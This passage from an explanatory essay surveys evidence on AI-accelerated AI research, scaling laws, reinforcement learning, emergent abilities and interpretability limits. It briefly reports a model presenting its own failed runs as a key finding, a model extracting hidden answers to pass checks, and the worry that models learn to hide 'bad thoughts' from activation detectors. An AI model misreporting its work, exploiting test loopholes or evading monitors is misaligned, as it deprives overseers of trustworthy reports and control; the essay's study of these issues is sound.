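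Google draws a more cautious conclusion about its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development from automation, although some components are getting automated while humans remain involved. Both findings can hold because, by the formula above, speeding up the automated components hardly changes the total if they are a small enough share of the whole.

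### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, examine its internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The assessment lasted eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees to it, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

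METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion is about how quickly the models improve, not how much faster each researcher works. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

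The result depends on how the data are analyzed. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The result also depends on whether the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that this reading doesn't hold once the internal models are included.

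It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR could compare Anthropic only with the company's own past, because there is no otherwise identical company working without AI.

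Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explains in the report that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the index calculation themselves, but for the rest they have to rely on METR's judgment of material they can't see.

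A dispute over an earlier report shows why the redactions matter. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had clearly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of a speed-up factor just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

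These decimals matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a doubling in the rate of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted text, but judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also quotes a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the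 company's early warning threshold.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Naam's ratios of benchmark horizons to horizons inside OpenAI and Google, 33 and 41 respectively, are for an 80% success rate. Naam also converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons and estimates that the best models could reach 26.7 hours by September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

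These times are surprisingly short, but the figures being compared differ in how they were obtained as well as in setting. The internal figures come from actual use, while the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index and is well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR said in May that its measurements were unreliable.

The hours may also not be comparable, because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's staff know their own projects. If a newcomer takes three times as long as an employee, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to 11.

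In an addendum, Naam takes up other objections from critics, including that some tasks at work are impossible as stated. If 15% of them are, an agent that passes 80% of all tasks of a given length passes 94% of the possible ones. On a curve with a β of 1, it would pass 80% of the possible tasks at four times that length. Together with the correction for newcomers, this would reduce a ratio of 33 to less than three. I have no evidence for either number, and real users do have to deal with impossible requests, but modest differences in method can account for much of a very large ratio.

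Part of the gap also comes from the choice of an 80% success rate. If METR's curve fits OpenAI's data, success rates of 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The working week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra is a little under 20 times as long. That is still a big gap, and Naam is still basically right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a task someone can hand over at work and expect to get back finished.

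Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less, and criticises it for that.

Naam's argument about growth is stronger. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. Differences in how people measure time would affect June and October alike, so they can't explain the slower growth. A shift towards harder assignments could, and OpenAI reports that its agents handle increasingly complex tasks. Four months is also a short period to infer a trend from. To test whether harder assignments explain the slower growth, OpenAI could run each new model on a fixed sample of old assignments.

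### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, from data analysis to graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for human work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. In October, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

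Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% tended to include the hardest parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, so a partly correct result can be worth much less than 65% of a correct one.

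The average also excludes a basic chart-making task that a model did well. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay low while models take over more of the work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch AI's capability index, were among the six that fell short in Hong's later round.

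### Where tests and field data agree and clash

Models do well on similar kinds of tasks in tests and in workplaces. The models Epoch AI studied did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, much like those METR studied. OpenAI's results fit this pattern less well, because its agents failed most of the complex inference coding tasks, even though coding is supposed to be their strength. Evidently, knowing that a task involves programming is not enough to predict whether an agent will complete it.

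The sources disagree about how long a task agents can complete and how much they speed up work. Time horizons on benchmarks run to days, but the tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI take minutes. Anthropic's index suggests that the rate of progress has doubled, while Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. The disagreement comes partly from differences between companies and methods, and partly from the work that people still do around the agent.

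Checking is a large part of that work, and it takes a lot of time because nobody knows in advance which attempts will fail. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of success on a task that takes a researcher three hours, and the researcher spends half an hour checking the result and does the task by hand if it is wrong. The average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. If the researcher could tell beforehand which tasks the agent would get right, and delegated only those and skipped the checking, the average would be 1.6 hours and the speed-up almost 1.9. The agent is equally capable in both cases, so the extra speed comes entirely from predicting its failures. Nobody can tell from a 46% success rate whether the agent will fail on a particular task.

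## Scaling curves, which forecast performance without explaining it

Developers can forecast a new model's pretraining loss before they train it, but not which tasks it will fail. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of 40%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Its perplexity is then 2.5, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

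### A formula for loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted this curve to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

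For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and took roughly as much computing power to train. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. DeepMind then built the smaller model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher as predicted. Adding data brings diminishing returns. Ten times as much data would cut Chinchilla's data term from 0.163 to 0.086, and another ten times would cut it only to 0.045.

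Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's charts, refitted the formula and found that some of the constants were wrong. Their fit gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but raises the floor E to 1.82 and cuts the part due to limited data from 0.163 to 0.075. Two fits can therefore give nearly the same forecast while dividing the loss differently among its parts.

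The formula also doesn't describe what the network computes. It represents a trillion-parameter model with two numbers. Researchers chose its form by fitting curves, although one theory derives similar curves by assuming that a model gradually learns many separate skills.

The constants also vary with how a model is built. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, a tiny fraction of what companies use, so the split may be different for frontier models.

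### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gives loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). He describes pretraining as a simple but "less interpretable process" that produces intelligence, which other methods then harness. OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, the staff trust this test because the code isn't public, so models can't have memorized it.

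GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and newer models are below 0.8. These values are lower than Chinchilla's mainly because the text is different, and code is more predictable than most prose.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so it used to fall by 2.2% a year (e^−0.022 = 0.978) and now falls by 14.4% (e^−0.156 = 0.856). Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

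The second line rests on less than a year of data, and other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold speed-up is unexpected, because the formula predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly if a company uses the same recipe and increases its computing power by a steady factor each year. Either OpenAI's training runs grew much faster in 2026, or its recipe improved unusually quickly, or the measurements are misleading.

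gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a backlog of improvements. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. After fixing its problems, the company could apply everything it had learned in the meantime and also use computing power that had been growing all along. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large run. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

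The flat stretch before the break fits this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The seven-fold speed-up therefore reflects how slowly OpenAI's pretraining improved before 2026 as much as how quickly it improves now.

Larger runs are part of gw's account, but they may matter less elsewhere. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. Outsiders had tended to assume more. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, so we can't check how much of OpenAI's progress came from larger runs.

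AI-assisted research could also explain part of the speed-up, as METR tentatively concluded for Anthropic. Much of the research behind OpenAI's early 2026 models must have been done in 2025 or earlier, so AI assistance is more likely to explain the later part of the decline than its start.

Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. We would expect this if a backlog explains much of OpenAI's break, since Anthropic had less of a pause to catch up from. But the comparison is weak because the two companies use different test data. Future data will be more informative, because a backlog runs out, whereas help from AI should grow as models improve.

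The shape of OpenAI's curve may also come partly from how it measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions doubts about whether the company corrected for a change of tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a 5% higher loss per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. A loss of 0.91 would become 0.96, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

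### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Benchmark scores rose only slightly faster in early 2026, though they should have taken off too if loss measured everything that makes a model capable. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025 and by 7.4 in the six months after that, far short of a seven-fold increase in pace.

METR proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5, which Techkoll summarises. A model's benchmark results depend both on how well it predicts the next token and on how well it uses a long series of tokens to reason and act. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. In 2024 and 2025, their next-token loss was almost flat while their written reasoning improved, and in 2026 the loss started to fall quickly. The indices let models use many output tokens, so they reflect both kinds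 of progress, and the total can rise steadily even when the balance changes.

This is a hypothesis, and METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. But the models in the table below show that at least the first half of the hypothesis is right. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's index come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column gives Epoch AI's own scores.

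| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores much lower. Loss does correctly rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o, neither of which has reinforcement-trained reasoning, so it remains useful for comparing models with similar later training.

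Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan objects to using it alone as the basis for limits on AI progress, because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds and because a company can change its training setup in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports a further objection, that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

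In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in loss. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of all open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress would therefore have continued without any improvement in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov is unsure whether it also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

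### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reinforcement learning also has scaling curves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. From the early part of a run, they could forecast the result of one that used 100,000 hours. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, but many only made the model reach it sooner. The forecasts are for problems similar to those used in training, so a developer can't use them to predict how well the model will do at other work.

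Developers can also improve performance by letting models write more reasoning before they answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared this method with additional reinforcement learning, using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. Matching the improvement from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in training therefore typically raises a score by half as many points as a tenfold increase in reasoning.

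Developers pay for training once, but they pay for thinking tokens with every answer. Ord argues that the early gains from reinforcement learning were affordable because companies had previously spent so little on it, and that most future gains would have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader of that post suggests checking this by comparing how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast the models' time horizons double. If the horizons double faster, the cost of having models do an hour's worth of human work is falling, and the longer horizons don't come only from using more tokens.

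METR's horizons kept growing quickly through 2026, but this doesn't refute Ord, because pretraining also improved again that year and the lower loss could have made up for slowing gains from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's analysis of the earlier acceleration, reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI couldn't separate the causes either, because reasoning models introduced longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning at about the same time. The one measure that showed no acceleration was an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

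These causes matter for METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up since late 2025. Commenting on that finding in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up could be the effect of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than of AI-assisted research. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained ten points over 3.5 at the same loss by February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning much further later that year.

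### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that the model has already produced, so it might only make good attempts more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

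An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem in 2% of its attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the first problem and a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

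Critics replied that a base model can reach a short numerical answer by luck if it gets enough attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the answer were correct. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent mathematics competitions, however many attempts both got. Another model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

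Other researchers questioned whether the training runs had been long and varied enough. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had more control over what the model knew beforehand, because they first taught it individual text-transforming functions. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of these functions. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, which it had not practised. Training it on worked examples of the same combinations didn't have this effect.

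The later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but Yue and colleagues' result still shows that much of the gain in ordinary training can come from reliability. For long tasks, the difference between gaining an ability and becoming more reliable is also less clear. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row about once in 38,000 attempts, which is too rare to be useful even if the model could be said to have the ability to do the whole task.

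### Sudden abilities

Long tasks also help explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

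In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the same models' scores improved smoothly.

If any mistake in a 100-step task spoils the result and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the probability is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten can therefore take a model from almost never completing the task to completing it in over a third of its attempts. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the figures for a real task would differ.

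This explains the jump, but the jump still matters because users need the whole task done. The explanation helps with forecasting only if researchers find the smooth measure before the jump. Later work also found jumps that a change of scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and followed them through pretraining. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold, even with a score that gave credit for partial progress. The threshold was about the same for small and large models.

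Researchers have had some success predicting such thresholds. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave weaker models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a lower level of general capability. They measured how this point moved with the amount of extra training and used that to estimate when the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the models they had tested.

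A factor of four gives little warning at the current rate of progress, and the method works only for tasks chosen in advance. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If its loss fell by 0.156 a year, a company would get from 0.76 to that range in about five months. But Pachocki's forecast doesn't specify those capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

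## Theoretical reasons why ability can arrive without an explanation

Nobody has to specify an ability in advance for training to produce it. A short argument suggests that we should expect ability to run ahead of explanation:

1. Training can make a model better at any task for which a procedure can score its attempts, even if nobody knows how the model does the task.
2. In programming and mathematics, such scores are cheap.
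3. Nobody has a comparable score for explanations of what a network computes.
4. Developers can therefore improve ability by optimisation, while it is a matter of luck whether the resulting network is easy to understand.

The last step also assumes that optimising for ability doesn't in itself make networks easier or harder to understand. That assumption and the third premise are the most doubtful parts of this feedback argument.

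### Training on a score

The first premise roughly describes how developers work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is on its way, but concedes that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

Scores don't help training, however, if every attempt gets the same one. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and training uses groups of 16 attempts. In about 98% of these groups every attempt fails, so none scores above average and there is nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore need tasks that the model already solves sometimes, or scoring that gives partial credit to attempts that come close.

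For code and mathematics, the second premise holds too. A test suite runs in seconds or minutes, and a proof checker such as Lean automatically verifies each step of a formal proof. Someone has to write the tests, but the same tests can then check every attempt by every model. The checks have loopholes. METR found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers. Training therefore improves whatever passes the check, even if it exploits a loophole.

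Models can't get all their ability from training on tasks that are easy to score, though, since METR found them improving even at designing evaluations, which is not such a task. Pretraining doesn't need a task score either, because the text already contains the next token the model is trained to predict.

### What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Training cannot teach a network something it has no way to compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so theorists ask which problems it can solve at all. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the answers, most of which come from comparing transformers with circuits made of logic gates.

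A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority". (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) Suppose someone rearranges five cups in a long series of moves, and we want to know their final order. Under a standard conjecture, this problem lies outside TC⁰, so no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for every length of series without writing down intermediate steps. The problem becomes easy if the transformer writes down the order of the cups after each move.

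Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much such notes help depends on how the number of written steps grows with n, the length of the input.

| Written steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those that need memory of about log n bits, a slight extension |
| Proportional to n | All those that need only a fixed number of states, such as the cups, and at most those that need memory proportional to n |
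| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To compute the next step, the transformer must retrieve what the machine last wrote at its current tape position, x. Attention computes averages, so at step i it yields x/i, and the same position has different values at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal remove this dependence on i by applying layer normalisation, a rescaling that transformers already contain, to the pair (x/i, 1/i). Two visits to the same position then produce identical vectors, which attention can match.

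The theorem applies to models that have a fixed number of layers but accept inputs of any length, and whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that each attention head divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the rest, that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and that each part of a layer can normalise a selected portion of its input. Standard transformers differ on all three points. The upper limits in the table hold without these three assumptions.

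The claim that written steps let a model do something otherwise impossible also rests on unproved conjectures about complexity. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proving limits on one kind of transformer would also establish limits on logic circuits that current techniques can't prove. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result for models with finite precision, which is closer to real hardware. There, written steps also let a model of constant depth solve serial problems that would otherwise require more and more layers.

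These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. A network can combine the moves of the cups in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 moves. If a round takes a few layers, a model with 93 layers could do this without writing anything down. We therefore can't conclude from the theory that a real model must write out its intermediate steps on a problem of ordinary size.

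Still, the results help explain how a network can gain so much ability without more layers. Part of the longer computation appears as text, but people may not be able to understand it, because the proof requires only that later passes can use the tokens.

### Scoring an explanation

Researchers have ways to score explanations, and the third premise has to allow for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) offers a simple practical test, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

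A complete copy of the weights fits perfectly but explains nothing, so a useful score for explanations must reward simplicity as well as fit. One natural way to do this is to look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks made of feed-forward layers like those in a transformer. It proves that finding the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, that gives the right output for even a single input is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do this quickly for every network. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still, and many versions of the problem stay hard even when the network's depth is limited or an approximate answer is enough.

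The five-digit adder that Quirke and colleagues analysed has 152 components, and therefore 2^152, or about 6 × 10^45, possible sets of them, which is too many to test. A researcher can instead delete one component at a time and keep each deletion that doesn't break the behaviour, which takes at most 11,628 tests. But this method may keep components that aren't needed. If one component adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, the method keeps both, because deleting either one alone spoils the result, even though deleting both would change nothing.

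*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) names these differences. A circuit is locally minimal if no single component can be removed, as with the circuit containing the useless pair. It is subset-minimal if no group of components can be removed either. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one that does the job. A subset-minimal circuit may be larger, because the network may do the same job elsewhere with fewer components.

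Adolfi and colleagues showed that a fast method can reach a more modest goal, finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works for a given input and has at least one indispensable component. A researcher lists the 152 components in any order and considers deleting them one after another. The circuit works with none deleted and fails with all deleted, so at some point in the list a single deletion breaks it. The researcher can find such a point in eight tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that deletion still works and contains an indispensable component, though perhaps also many unnecessary ones.

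The hardness results are about the worst case, which includes networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks may have much more regular structure. For example, the method in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* has an NP-complete step that modern solvers often handle efficiently. Training is an even better reason not to read too much into worst-case hardness. Fitting a network perfectly to its data is also NP-hard in general, even with three neurons, and developers train huge networks anyway. They settle for weights that are good enough, and researchers could likewise settle for good enough explanations. But developers have a score that takes little compute, so they can check at every step whether they are getting closer.

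Another problem for that score is that several explanations can fit one network equally well. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One part checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another part checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. If the network gives the right answer as long as either part works, each part is a sufficient circuit, and the two may be the same size. The network does both, but a search for the smallest circuit would leave one out.

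Even a single component can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron has only received inputs of 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. It might be multiplying its inputs or picking the smaller one, since both descriptions fit every case so far. But for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, multiplying gives 0.25 and picking the smaller gives 0.5, so the choice of description matters when the network receives new kinds of input. In small networks, where researchers can list every candidate, a single algorithm can match several subspaces of the activations and pass the standard causal test perfectly in each.

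Some of this comes from loose criteria. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván examined a widely used set of formal conditions, which require a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. They found circuits that meet all three conditions but contain smaller circuits that also do. Methods for finding circuits are also sensitive to the examples they are given. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which one method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when the prompts were paraphrased.

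An explanation may not need to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any description that does so reliably, and two descriptions that agree on every input and every edit to the model are equally good for that purpose. But if they agree only on the cases that someone tested, at least one of them must be wrong about the others.

Even if researchers found a convincing score that was easy to compute, training a model to do well on it might make the score unreliable. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post about the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual worry that if developers penalise "bad thoughts" detected in a model's activations, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. Goodfire instead splits each training update into meaningful components and chooses which to apply. The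 post leaves open whether this makes enough of a difference.

The third premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Scores for explanations exist, but they are less reliable than a test suite and riskier to optimise.

### Why features may share neurons

The theory of superposition gives a reason to think that training a network to perform better can also make it harder to read, because a network can sometimes reduce its loss by mixing several features in the same neurons. Developers may therefore be less likely to get a readable network by luck than if ability and legibility were unrelated.

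Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with very small networks. They made up a list of features x, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

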